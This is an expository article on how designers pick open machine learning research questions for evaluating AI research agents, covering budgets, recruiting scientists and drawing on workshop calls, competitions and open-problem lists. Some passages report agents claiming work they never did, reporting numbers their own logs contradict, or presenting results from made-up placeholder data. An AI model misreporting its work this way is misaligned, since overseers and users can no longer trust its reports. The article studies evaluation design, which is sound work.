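# Choosing open machine learning research questions that fit an evaluation budget

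## What an evaluation needs from an open research question

A research agent is an AI model equipped with tools. It plans, writes code, runs experiments and reports results without step-by-step human direction. To evaluate one, a designer gives it a research task, a deadline, a computer and access to graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most machine learning). The agent works for hours or days and hands in a trained model, a program or a paper, which a grader scores. Several agents attempt the same tasks, often more than once each, and the designer compares their scores with one another or with human researchers' scores.

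Most evaluations of this kind use verifiable tasks, whose results a program can score against a fixed metric or a known answer. In the machine learning benchmark PostTrainBench, for example, the agent receives a small language model and a fixed amount of time to train it further. A program then measures how well the model answers a set of test questions.

An open research question is one with no established answer when the designer builds the evaluation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent such a question about tabular foundation models, which make predictions from spreadsheet-like data. The agent had to design a detector that warns when the data reaching such a model no longer resemble its training data. It had no single metric to improve, and had to decide which signals might reveal a shift, which datasets would make a fair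 test, and how many failures would justify giving up. It tried a few signals from the model's internals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on the same problem and graded the attempt, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The word "open" causes some confusion because many benchmark designers apply it to the method, not the answer. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, describes 100 "open-ended research problems" in which an agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution and is measured against an expert's solution. The agent may try any method, but the scale is fixed, so these are verifiable tasks. Conversely, 70 of the 100 tasks in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) give the agent no computable measure of its progress, yet each has a human reference result. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) draws a more useful distinction,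 based on whether the expected result is already available when the designer constructs the task.

The two categories can overlap. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 unpublished research directions from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories. For some, the goal is a method that beats a baseline on a metric chosen in advance, and a program could check the result even though nobody has published such a method. About half are exploratory, such as finding where a simulation method breaks down, and the agent must first work out which experiment would answer the question.

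### Why designers set questions without answers

On a verifiable task, an agent can make a change, read the score, keep the change if the score went up, and repeat. Kirgis and colleagues argue that much of AI research cannot be done this way, because improving a metric does not lead an agent to a good set of hypotheses, to a decision about what evidence would settle the question, or to the recognition that an approach has failed and it should start over. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) adds that a system can keep improving on an accurate score while working on a question it should abandon, since the score does not measure whether the question is worth pursuing.

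Recent results fit this argument but do not prove it. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the expert solutions on 86% of Xuan's problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, both passed the experts within the first two hours, mostly by tailoring or combining established methods. Lee and colleagues tested nine agents, including Opus 5.5, and none of the agents' 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In one METR test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

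These comparisons change several things at once. Lee and colleagues required each paper to pass every item on their checklist, and 114 of the 135 papers failed on integrity, most often because they claimed work that the agent never did or reported numbers that its own records contradicted. Those failures are serious, but they are different from choosing the wrong hypothesis. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two research questions, and their graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

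Verifiable tasks can also test some experimental judgment, including the choice of experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model under test chose and interpreted experiments while a separate, fixed agent wrote all the code. Every task had a numerical score. The best model, again Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, a model that is given a metric does not need to decide what would count as an answer.

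Researchers disagree about how much that decision matters for AI progress. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of Kirgis's co-authors, concede that making existing AI systems faster and cheaper is a verifiable task on which progress has been rapid. They doubt that such work alone leads to broad self-improvement. Evaluations that use open questions also have a limit, because an agent that receives its question from a designer has not chosen it.

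### What an attempt costs

Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so eight processors running for three hours use 24 GPU-hours, or one GPU-day. The figure means little without the type of processor, because a newer chip does more work in the same hour. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science tasks, lists the chip for each GPU task and sets separate allowances for the agent's GPU-hours and for scoring its submissions. Evaluations also differ in which hours they count. Jaffe and Sherburn count only the time when the processor is busy, so their agents may spread 40 hours of use of an Nvidia H100 chip over up to 120 hours of elapsed time.

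An attempt budget is the compute, model usage and time that one agent gets for one attempt at one question. Kirgis and colleagues allowed six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate credit for GPUs, and relied on the original researchers' estimates of how much compute an answer would need. Agents may not use all of a large budget, and using more of it may not improve their results. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave each of ten agents 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. The agents used between 19 and about 1,000 GPU-hours, and those that used more did not produce models that people rated more highly.

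The evaluation budget is the sum of the attempt budgets over all questions, agents and repeats, plus grading. It grows quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models on eight tasks, six times each with a few gaps, for about 950 attempts and at most roughly 38,000 H100-hours, not counting the models' own usage or the 24 human experts. Even small tasks add up. The experiments in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) took over a thousand two-hour runs on ordinary processors with a small model, and the paper estimates that repeating them with a frontier model would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

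### Four requirements

A question has to be open, tractable, not trivial, and possible to judge.

Using an open question protects against contamination, which occurs when the agent can get all or most of the answer from its training data or the web. If a question is contaminated, the evaluation measures recall or search. A question can qualify as open even if some people already have an answer. In a shadow evaluation, the method Kirgis and colleagues used, the question comes from an unpublished paper whose authors already have their own answer.

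A question is tractable if an agent can answer it to a stated standard of evidence within the compute, time and data provided. The same question can therefore be tractable in one evaluation but not in another. For example, testing whether method A beats method B might require one training run of each, or ten runs of each with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's randomness), which takes ten times as much compute. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) similarly defines a testable hypothesis relative to declared limits on data, experiments and resources.

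A trivial question is a problem because an evaluation has to show differences between agents, and it can't if every agent finds the answer in an hour. Designers want headroom, the gap between what current agents achieve and the best achievable result. A question that no agent can answer is hardly better, unless the grading measures partial success. In Lee and colleagues' evaluation, all nine agents had an overall pass rate of zero, but the integrity check alone separated them. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of 15 papers, Opus 5.5 on four, and six agents on none.

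Answers to open research questions are hard to judge because there is no answer key. In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) accept a problem without a known answer if it comes with a criterion for recognising or refuting a proposed solution. Lee and colleagues had each scientist state in advance what a successful paper must establish, and gave the agents those conditions. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) has graders rate research ideas on a five-level scale for how credibly an experiment could verify them, without considering the budget. Leaving the budget out of this rating is sensible because many experiments that fit the budget would settle nothing, and some decisive ones would exceed it.

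*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar list of criteria to select unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The questions had to be well-defined, difficult, approachable and objective, where "approachable" means solvable in principle. Machine learning questions need the stricter condition because answering them usually takes experiments, which cost money.

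Five invented questions show how the requirements sort candidates when the attempt budget is a few GPU-days:

| Question | Open? | Tractable? | Not trivial? | Judgeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does randomly flipping training images help a small image classifier? | No, textbooks cover it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which of two small models scores higher on a dataset released last week? | Yes | Yes | No, a single test settles it | Yes |
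| What mix of code and prose produces the best 100-billion-parameter language model? | Yes, in public at least | No | Yes | Yes, once "best" has a definition |
| Why do large neural networks work on data they have never seen? | Yes | Nobody can say | Yes | No, researchers disagree on what an answer would look like |
| On ten named datasets, do a tabular model's internals reveal shifted data sooner than its outputs do? | Only a literature search can tell | Probably | Probably | Yes |

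### Where the requirements conflict

The first two rows of the table illustrate the problem with questions that need little compute or time. If an interesting question takes only one GPU and an afternoon to answer, somebody has probably answered it. Those still open tend to be either new ones, whose model or dataset has only just appeared, or ones that nobody cared enough to ask. The new ones are valuable, but only for a short time.

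Important questions, however, tend to need a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) names realism and cost as two notable challenges in benchmarking AI research, since providing GPUs at a realistic scale is expensive at some sizes and impractical at others. The sample tasks published by OpenRSI, an open research community, concern the development of large models, and a single run takes between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn's entire compute budget, for some 950 attempts, would cover about two runs of OpenRSI's pre-training task. A designer can ask the question about a model a thousand times smaller, but the answer may not hold at the size that made the question important.

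Difficulty conflicts with tractability only when it comes from scale. A question can be hard because it needs a month on a large cluster, or because the obvious experiment is misleading and a better one takes thought. Designers with small budgets want the second kind, which is harder to find and to recognise in advance. They can also make questions artificially hard, but Nie and colleagues warn that when experts do this to exam questions, the questions become less realistic and drift away from anything people need to know.

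The conflict between keeping a question open and being able to judge its answer seems the hardest to escape. Each condition that makes an answer easier to grade also gives the agent information about what the answer should look like. Lee and colleagues describe their procedure as narrowing an unbounded space of possible papers, first by fixing the direction and then by adding the scientist's conditions. Enough narrowing turns an open question back into a verifiable task. Narrowing also favours some kinds of research over others. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tasks about the mechanism behind an effect never came with an explicit metric, while tasks about incremental improvements could. Jaffe and Sherburn say they designed their tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback.

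### From candidate pool to accepted question

Designers usually work through these demands in sequence. They collect a candidate pool, which is every question gathered before any screening, and write each question precisely enough that two readers would agree on what counts as an answer. They estimate the resources needed to answer it, search the literature for existing answers, and remove questions that are too easy. A person or an agent then makes a pilot run, a trial attempt, and the designers accept the question if nothing has gone wrong. Each check that removes questions is a screen, and it makes sense to start with the screens that take the least work, because the later ones take skilled labour. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate an average of 30 hours to design and build each of their tasks. Screening removes most candidates. Wang and colleagues started with 423 problems from many industries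 and kept 20 for their first release. Nie and colleagues began with about three million unanswered questions and reduced them to 33,916 with automatic rules, then to 7,685 with language models and to 500 with human reviewers. The order is looser in practice, since a pilot run often reveals that the question needs rewriting, and the rewritten question needs different resources and may already have a published answer.

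## Asking working researchers for questions

The most direct way to collect candidate questions is to ask researchers what they want to find out. They know what remains unanswered in their field, roughly how much work an answer would take, and what evidence would convince them. They can also clarify an ambiguous phrase later, whereas a designer who takes a question from a workshop call has to guess what it means.

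Lee and colleagues document their process in unusual detail and publish every correction their scientists made to the tasks. Their 15 problems came from 10 scientists, and only some concern machine learning. Three are labelled "scientific machine learning", and at least three more, in chemistry and materials science, use learned models of how atoms interact. The others range from quantum computing to colour perception, and none is about language models. Designers of machine learning evaluations can therefore reuse the procedure more easily than the questions.

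### Whom to recruit

Lee and colleagues began with published or nearly published papers and applied three criteria. They had to be able to recruit one of the paper's first or last authors. The paper's experiments had to be computational, so that an agent could carry out a follow-up in code alone. Papers from 2024 or earlier also had to be cited often by other researchers in their field. This last criterion applied to eight papers. The other seven date from 2026, too recent for citations to mean much, so the team relied on the scientist's view that the work was worth building on.

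Starting from a paper is practical because its code and data already exist. The team placed both in the agent's workspace, so the agent did not have to rebuild them and an attempt tested whether it could pursue something new.

The first criterion also limits the pool to people the designers can reach. Fourteen of the 15 papers have an author from a US national laboratory, and the team added the other one to cover physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a known equation. Kirgis and colleagues recruited people even closer to their team. Both of their questions came from co-authors of the evaluation, and a member of its core team co-wrote the paper on tabular models. Close contacts are easier to ask for several rounds of help, but their questions probably reflect the interests of the people running the evaluation.

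### What to ask

Lee and colleagues put two questions to each scientist:

1. What follow-up to your own paper has nobody published, as far as you know, that could be published if someone did it well?
2. What criteria would a submission have to meet for you to say that it had pursued this direction successfully?

The scientists answered the first question in two or three sentences and added any constraints the task had to respect. The second question is harder to answer and more useful, because a researcher can easily name a promising topic without having decided what would count as progress on it.

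Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers with unpublished papers to state their research question without hinting at promising approaches, which takes some care because the researchers already know which approaches worked. The Terminal-Bench call for contributions (2026), for a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, invites researchers to submit problems they have had to build, run, debug or solve themselves. Designers who want open questions can ask researchers for the next step in their work instead, since requests for finished work produce tasks with known answers.

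Neither question above mentions a budget. The team asked about compute afterwards and supplied what the scientists considered adequate. A designer with a fixed budget would do better to include it in the request, for example: "What would you ask a capable student to find out with one GPU and two weeks, and which results would change what you do next?" The second half helps exclude questions that are interesting only if the answer is yes.

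### Turning the reply into a task

Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 expand each scientist's reply, a few sentences long, into a task specification for the agent and two rubrics, or checklists, for the grader. One rubric covers what the follow-up must establish, and the other covers integrity.

One of the machine learning problems illustrates what the specification contains. An X-ray instrument can take only a limited number of measurements in the time available, so a program chooses each new one based on those already made. The original paper used kriging, a statistical method that estimates a surface from scattered points and the uncertainty of that estimate between them. The scientist wanted a faster rule for choosing the next measurement than the two existing ones, SMART and gSMART. Researchers can test such rules without an instrument by using mathematical functions whose true shape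 they know.

| Part of the specification | Content for the X-ray problem |
|---|---|
| Follow-up direction and background | Find a rule that reconstructs the test functions faster than SMART and gSMART |
| Components held fixed | The kriging model, and a single procedure for fitting its settings on every function |
| Design space left to the agent | The rule for choosing the next measurement |
| Success conditions | A substantial speedup on at least four of five functions |
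| Required deliverables | Paper, code and logs, including three measures of error and uncertainty for every method |
| Required conduct | No hand-tuning for individual functions, and disclosure of any rewritten software components |
| Compute and operating constraints | A machine with 32 virtual processors and no GPU, with no time limit |

The direction alone would be hard to grade, because "faster" could mean 2% faster on one function. The first draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of the five functions, which is still vague. After the scientist's correction, a speedup counts as substantial if the new rule needs no more than half the measurements to match the error that both old rules reach with the full number. For most of the measurement budgets tested, its error must also be at least one standard deviation below theirs. Nobody knows whether such a rule exists, so the question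 is still open, but a grader can now tell whether a submission contains one.

The exact threshold matters. One agent reported a substantial speedup on one function and no clear gain on another. On the remaining three, it matched SMART with 55% to 57% of the measurements, narrowly missing the 50% limit. A lenient grader could have said that the agent improved on the vast majority of the functions under the draft's wording, but it fell well short under the final wording.

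The scientist cannot simply set a target for the exploratory half of the directions. One exploratory direction concerns colour perception. People judge a large colour difference to be smaller than the sum of the small steps that make it up, and the scientist wanted to know whether this effect follows the eye's three types of cone cell. The draft compared the cone explanation with a single alternative. The scientist replaced that alternative with five other ways to describe colour, and required the agent to compare the cones with whichever performed best. Specifying a fair test makes the question gradable, and a well-supported "no" is as acceptable as a "yes".

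### What the scientists corrected

The scientists reviewed the drafts line by line on a web page and made 112 edits. Some corrected factual errors that would have penalised agents unfairly. The draft of the X-ray problem was written as if a software package already included SMART and gSMART, but the agent would have had to write both. A quantum computing draft required counts of logic gate types that the specified software does not produce.

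A more serious error affected a problem about simulating plasma waves on a quantum chip. The scientist proposed adding a new interaction between the chip's quantum bits. In the AI-written draft, the agent had to choose a plasma phenomenon first and then model it. The draft was precise and gradable, but this required the agent to know part of the answer already, because there are many ways to add the interaction and it is unclear what each would describe. The scientist reversed the order, so that the agent first commits to one version of the interaction and then works out which phenomenon it represents. About a dozen edits follow from this change.

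Other edits made the tasks less demanding. One problem concerns a neural network that solves a whole family of equations at once. The draft required the network to handle varying boundary conditions and several types of equation, and the agent to map where the method stops working. The scientist made all three requirements optional, although the one-line description of the direction still mentions boundary conditions. Seeing the goals written out as requirements seems to have changed the scientist's mind about how much to expect from one paper.

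The plasma-wave problem received 31 of the 112 corrections, while four problems received three or fewer. Few corrections may mean that the draft was good or that the scientist read it quickly. A designer could ask contributors to explain the task in their own words, or to say how they would grade an imaginary submission that narrowly misses one condition. Either would tell the designer more than asking for comments.

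### The compute provided and the result

Lee and colleagues asked the scientist behind each paper for advice on resources. They assigned a machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs to six problems and the 32-processor machine without a GPU to the other nine. They set no time limit. Since agents often stopped before finishing, the team restarted them in the same workspace for up to five rounds.

The 135 attempts took 1,943 hours, or about 14 hours each on average. An attempt of that length on a GPU problem would occupy eight H200s for a total of 115 GPU-hours, even if the agent left some of them idle. Asking contributors what they need is a sensible way to avoid giving a question too little compute, but it makes the evaluation budget depend on their answers.

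Some agents acted as though compute were scarce even when they had no deadline. On an image-processing problem that called for learning 64 filters from colour images, GLM-5.3 estimated that the runs would take too long and used 16 filters on fewer and smaller images. Designers who want the full experiment may need to tell the agent that it has time for it.

Every agent had an overall pass rate of zero, but many of the failures were procedural. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate, for example because they lacked a timestamped plan from before the experiments. Only 83 submissions missed one of the scientific targets, and the other 52 failed the scientists' checklist for different reasons. The agents still differed in the share of checklist conditions they met, from 44% for GLM-5.3 to 84% for GPT-6 Astra.

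Nobody had pursued these directions before, so it is unclear whether a competent human scientist could meet all the conditions with the same resources. The contributors believed the directions could lead to publishable papers, but a published paper does not normally have to meet every condition on a list this long.

### Open calls

Recruiting scientists one by one produced 15 problems. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, uses an open call and had 376 contributors in 22 countries by its first release in August 2026. Its tasks are verifiable, and its call explicitly excludes open-ended work such as generating hypotheses, but the way the call is organised is still useful to designers who want open questions.

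A contributor can pitch an idea informally on a chat server before submitting a written proposal, and builds the task only after reviewers approve the proposal. The reviewers look for tasks that follow a real research workflow, have an objectively checkable result and are too hard for current agents. Once the task is finished, specialists in the field assess whether it is scientifically sound, technical reviewers examine how it is built and scored, and another reviewer does a final quality check.

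According to the Terminal-Bench release notes, researchers submitted 920 proposals, of which reviewers approved 464. Contributors built and submitted 386 tasks, and 70 entered the first release. The proposal stage removed about half of the ideas before anyone had invested much work. But more than four in five of the tasks that contributors had already built were also left out of the first release, though some may enter later ones. For open questions, a designer could add a stage between proposing and building, in which the contributor writes only the success conditions and a compute estimate.

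The call also set a target that leading models should solve only 10% to 20% of the tasks at release, but Claude Opus 5 solved 30%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solves 68.1% of the same 70 tasks on the current leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*. Collecting and reviewing tasks takes months, so contributors have to write tasks for agents more capable than those that exist at the time.

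### Why contributors might hold back

Lee and colleagues asked researchers for an unpublished idea that could become a paper. A researcher has good reason to keep such an idea private, especially since the team released the finished benchmark publicly. All proposals to Terminal-Bench also appear on a public board. Contributors may therefore offer their second-best ideas, or ones they have decided not to pursue. One could check this by comparing the questions they gave with the papers they publish over the next few years.

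Authorship is one way to reward researchers who contribute questions. Under ResearchClawBench's *Open Call for Contributions*, which covers AI research as well as the natural sciences, anyone who contributes enough accepted tasks becomes a co-author of the benchmark's paper. However, tying the reward to the number of tasks encourages people to submit ones that are quick to write. One of the call's examples is also to reproduce a published paper's results, which is not an open question. Scientists from several national laboratories are co-authors of *Into the Unknown*, though the paper does not describe this as a reward for contributing problems.

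Money is a less suitable way to get researchers to contribute questions. A fee can compensate them for the hours they spend writing a specification, but a fee large enough to make up for giving up a potential paper would be hard to justify for one question out of 15.

Terminal-Bench offers better tools as another incentive. AI companies train and test their models against the benchmark, so scientists who contribute a workflow can expect future models to handle it better. This appeals to people who want to hand over tedious work. It is a weaker reason to contribute open questions, because many scientists want to work on those themselves, and the call includes a promise not to replace them in the creative part of research.

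Contributors of open questions might also hope for an answer, but so far they have received little. The researchers who worked with Kirgis and colleagues rejected both agents' papers, although each contained minor findings of interest. In one, training a language model only on the style of misaligned responses did not cause the broader misbehaviour that training on harmful content can produce.

Confidentiality makes contributing a question less risky. One of the two papers behind that evaluation was still private when the results appeared, so the team withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for that question. The contributing authors had already written their own paper, so they had less to lose anyway. But readers cannot check the withheld attempt.

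### Questions from an organisation's own staff

An organisation that evaluates agents can also take questions from its own work, as Kinniment and colleagues did with METR's test of designing evaluations. The staff who scored the designs were well placed to judge them because they design evaluations themselves and know which ones they would use. Their involvement in METR's work also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a rejected design was poor or did not fit METR's plans.

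AI companies' research staff would be an especially valuable source, since they work on the questions that matter most for claims about AI speeding up AI research. However, a question can reveal what a company is working on. METR faced a similar problem with evidence about the pace of research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The two had agreed in advance that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

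A similar agreement could work for confidential questions. The designer would publish the number of questions withheld, their general subject and the compute allowed for each. Readers would still have to trust that the questions were open and that the company had not chosen ones that suited its own models.

### Extensions of the contributor's own work

All 15 directions in *Into the Unknown* extend the contributor's own paper, because Lee and colleagues asked for extensions. This keeps the questions concrete and makes the contributor a competent judge. But contributors asked to extend their own work are unlikely to propose abandoning their method for a rival one, or to ask whether their original result was wrong.

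Some of the questions are also closely related. Two of the three labelled as scientific machine learning come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and concern the same family of statistical models. Their specifications received the same correction about which error measures to report. Two of the quantum computing problems build on the same algorithm. Fifteen problems with overlaps like these provide less information than fifteen independent ones, since an agent that is good at one of a pair will probably be good at the other. A designer can limit this by accepting one question per contributor, or by also asking each contributor for a question about somebody else's paper.

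### Estimates of cost

Researchers may underestimate the resources needed to answer a question, for instance by remembering the runs that went into the final paper and forgetting the failed ones. The authors who advised Kirgis and colleagues had spent far more time and GPU-hours on their own projects than the agents received. However, they were estimating the resources needed for only one question from each paper, and neither agent used all of its resources. The reviewers mainly criticized the choice of experiments and data, not the number of runs. These attempts therefore did not show whether the estimates were right.

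Contributors can also notice when someone else has underestimated the compute a question needs. In a problem about laser beams crossing in a plasma, the AI-written draft let agents run smaller and coarser simulations than those in the original paper. The scientist warned that either change could invalidate the result, because too coarse a simulation produces numerical artefacts and in too small a domain noise drowns out the signal. A designer without experience of such simulations would probably not have known that the question required a minimum amount of compute.

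### When contributors judge the answers

People who have spent months on a question may prefer answers that resemble their own. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but some of their evidence suggests that this bias did not decide the outcome. Both reviewers said that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so they were not rejecting an unfamiliar approach. AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers also raised many of the same objections. However, the evidence comes from only two reviewers and two poor papers, and bias would matter more for a good paper that took an unexpected approach.

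Contributors who write the success conditions in advance can't change the standard after they see the result, but their preferences can still shape the conditions. The task in one materials science problem is to find a new way to describe the surroundings of an atom. The draft allowed either a single description for all elements or a different one for each, and the scientist added that a uniform description would earn a higher score. This may be good scientific judgment, but it gives an advantage to agents that share it. Other scientists widened the choice, and one of them dropped a rule against changing the original neural network's design.

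Lee and colleagues checked whether the conditions captured what the scientists wanted. They showed each paper's author three submissions without saying which agent wrote each one. The authors made 41 criticisms about whether the submissions achieved the stated goal, and the rubric-based grading agreed with all 41. On scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered 89% of the criticisms, and the grading agreed with 69% of those covered. Contributors can apparently say in advance what would make a submission fail, but find it harder to specify what would make it good. No submission met all the conditions, so the comparison could not test whether a contributor might still consider the question unanswered after a paper satisfied the whole list.

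## Taking questions from workshop calls, surveys and open-problem lists

Asking researchers directly produces precise questions but few of them, 15 in the case of Lee and colleagues. Designers who need more candidates, or who lack the contacts, can start from documents in which researchers have already written down what they do not know. Some of these documents leave far more work to the designer than others:

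| Source | What it supplies | What the designer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop call | A topic, with a list of themes | The question, and everything needed to judge an answer |
| Survey article | A bottleneck that holds a field back | A specific case of the bottleneck, and a test of whether a method overcomes it |
| Open-problem list | Sometimes a question, and sometimes a guess at the effort | Definitions, a compute estimate and a check that the question is still open |
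| Competition | A task with data, a metric and usually a human score | A question that the metric does not already settle |

### Workshop calls and surveys

Machine learning conferences host workshops, short meetings on a single theme. The organisers publish a call for papers that explains why the theme matters and lists the topics they want covered. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) turned such calls into 201 research tasks. They started with every workshop held over three years at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three of the field's main conferences, then removed duplicates and kept the workshops that had complete information and addressed a general audience. None of these rules concerned difficulty, compute or whether anyone had already answered the questions.

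Each task consists of a workshop's overview and list of topics, so the agent has to come up with the research question. One workshop, on trust in language models, listed eight topics, including guardrails, explainability and error detection. The instructions were to focus on one topic and propose an idea in at most 200 words. The model proposed TrustPath, a system meant to build trust by detecting a language model's errors, explaining them to users and learning from the users' corrections. This is closer to a product plan than a research question. Testing whether it builds trust would also require human participants, and the agent had only a computer.

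Letting the agent choose its question makes sense if the designer wants to test that choice, but it makes agents hard to compare. Two agents given the same call will probably investigate different questions, and one may score higher by picking an easier one. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in one part of their evaluation by having all six models write a research proposal for the same idea, drawn at random for each workshop from those the models had proposed. A designer could take this further by having models generate candidate questions from workshop calls, screening them, and giving every agent the same questions from those that pass.

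Chen and colleagues had agents run experiments on only 10 of the 201 tasks, which they picked by hand to keep the work manageable. All ten came from ICLR 2025 workshops, and seven belong to the category "trustworthy AI", so they represent the full set poorly. The agent had four Nvidia RTX 3090 GPUs and could not run open models with more than eight billion parameters. In eight of the ten tasks, it reported results based on made-up or placeholder data, often after its code had failed to run. Chen and colleagues suggest that infeasible ideas may also have contributed. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed, but any agent that chooses its own question can still pick one it lacks the resources to answer.

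Workshop calls also date quickly. Organisers publish them to attract papers on the listed topics, so some of the questions have been answered by the time the workshop ends. A call is most useful for learning which topics researchers currently want to discuss. The accepted papers, especially their limitations sections, are a better source of specific research questions.

Survey articles, which review a field's literature, usually bring the designer closer to a specific question than workshop calls do. *AlphaIdeaBench* has models propose research ideas from both. One of its workshop calls, on AI agents for science, lists four broad themes but no particular bottleneck, whereas a survey on tool use lists numbered challenges. One challenge is to pick the right software tool from thousands when the documentation is too long for the model to read at once. The designer still has to decide how many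 tools to include, which methods to compare and how large a difference would matter.

### Competitions

Conferences also host competitions, in which teams try to get the best score on a shared task. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven of them, selected by three criteria. First, the task had to require a new method, not just a brute-force search over settings. Second, it could not be solvable by applying a standard algorithm or rewording a prompt. Third, the starter code, data and scoring procedure had to be public, and the computing requirements had to be manageable.

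Most competitions failed these tests. Zhang and colleagues excluded some because newer general-purpose models had largely solved the problem, and others because they were too old, put little emphasis on new algorithms, or lacked the data and code needed to reproduce the scoring. They also excluded competitions that judges scored qualitatively. That is reasonable for a benchmark that reports numbers, but it removes contests in which entrants have to explain something, and those are the most likely to contain an open question.

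The seven tasks include merging several language models into one, predicting rainfall from satellite data, and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model). Each task limits a solution's GPU memory and sets a maximum running time of between half an hour and three and a half hours. The agent has five hours per attempt, or ten for the rainfall task. Competitions therefore give a designer tasks that human teams have already completed with known resources, which workshop calls do not. The tasks still needed adapting, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote every starter kit into a common format and hid the test data from the agent. Where the original test set was unavailable, they made a new one and, if they could, reran the winning solution on it.

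They scored agents on a scale where 0 is the organisers' baseline and 100 is the best human entry. The best agent averaged 9.3, but all the models date from early 2025 or before, so this is weak evidence about current agents. The scores on individual tasks are more useful for choosing questions. GPT-4o scored 47.5 on rainfall, probably because similar solutions were easy to find online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39.9 on recovering hidden triggers from a sabotaged language model, where the baseline was close to random guessing. A weak baseline or a well-known solution can therefore make a competition look like a research problem that agents are partly solving.

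Zhang and colleagues describe these as open research problems, but all seven are verifiable tasks. A designer can use a competition's data and metric to study a question whose answer is not on the leaderboard, such as whether the highest-ranked unlearning methods keep their ranking when the examples to be forgotten are unusual. The compute needed is easy to estimate from the original contest.

### Lists of open problems in machine learning

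The best-known list of this kind in machine learning may be Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, component by component, how a trained neural network produces its output. Nanda wrote the list for newcomers and graded the problems by difficulty:

| Grade | Nanda's description |
|---|---|
| A | Good for beginners, a few days to two weeks after some training |
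| B | Approachable for beginners, at least several weeks |
| C | Harder or less clearly defined, perhaps a two- to three-month internship |
| D | Ambitious, but only a rough idea that still needs planning |

Nanda calls these grades very rough guesses. They estimate a person's time, which is a poor guide to what an agent needs. A newcomer may spend most of two weeks learning the tools, while an agent that already knows them spends its time waiting for training runs. Many of the problems still suit a small budget because they concern language models with one to four layers.

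Marius Hobbhahn and contributors' *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* (2025) covers the evaluation of AI models. Many of its entries include a difficulty rating, a time estimate and the name of the person who suggested them, so a designer knows whom to ask if an entry is ambiguous. One entry proposes giving an AI system a very hard open-ended task and measuring how long the system keeps making progress. This entry has a difficulty rating of "medium" and a time estimate of one to three months.

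Many of the entries are requests to build something, such as a dataset or a software tool, so an evaluation designer would have to find the question behind the project. One is a request for a realistic demonstration of an AI system scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its users would reject. Hobbhahn adds that a report of three months of failed attempts would also be useful, as evidence that current alignment methods work fairly well. Few lists specify in advance what a negative result would mean, which the designer needs to know for every question.

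### Rewriting an entry as a bounded question

Entries on such lists often need a lot of rewriting. The *Problem Submission Template* (2026) is a helpful form for this. MICDE, a computational science institute at the University of Michigan, wrote it for a registry of scientific problems. Contributors state the question, the shape of the answer, how an independent group could check it, and a rough estimate of the compute. For a yes-or-no question, they also say what a valid demonstration of each outcome must contain. If they cannot estimate the compute, they say what they would need to know first.

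Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which tracks progress on Nanda's list, includes the question of whether a three-layer attention-only model fixes bugs in the induction heads of a two-layer model. The spreadsheet lists it as grade B and records no work on it.

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. An attention-only model is a simplified language model that keeps only the layers relating each token to earlier ones. An induction head is a component of such a model that continues repeated sequences. If "Claire Dupont" appears early in a text and "Claire" appears again later, the induction head makes "Dupont" a more likely next word. The bug occurs because the same name can correspond to different tokens. "Claire" may be a single token after a space but two tokens, "Cl" and "aire", at the start of a text. The later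 token then has no exact match earlier in the text, and the induction head may fail.

The entry does not specify which three-layer model to use or how much improvement counts as a fix. A three-layer model is larger, so it probably predicts most text better, and any improvement on these names might be unrelated to the bug.

A bounded version could be "Does a third attention layer at least halve the accuracy lost when two occurrences of a name correspond to different tokens?"

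| Part of the question | Content |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The training text, the size of each layer, the training settings, the way text is split into tokens, and 2,000 test passages |
| Varied | The number of layers, two or three, with five seeds for each |
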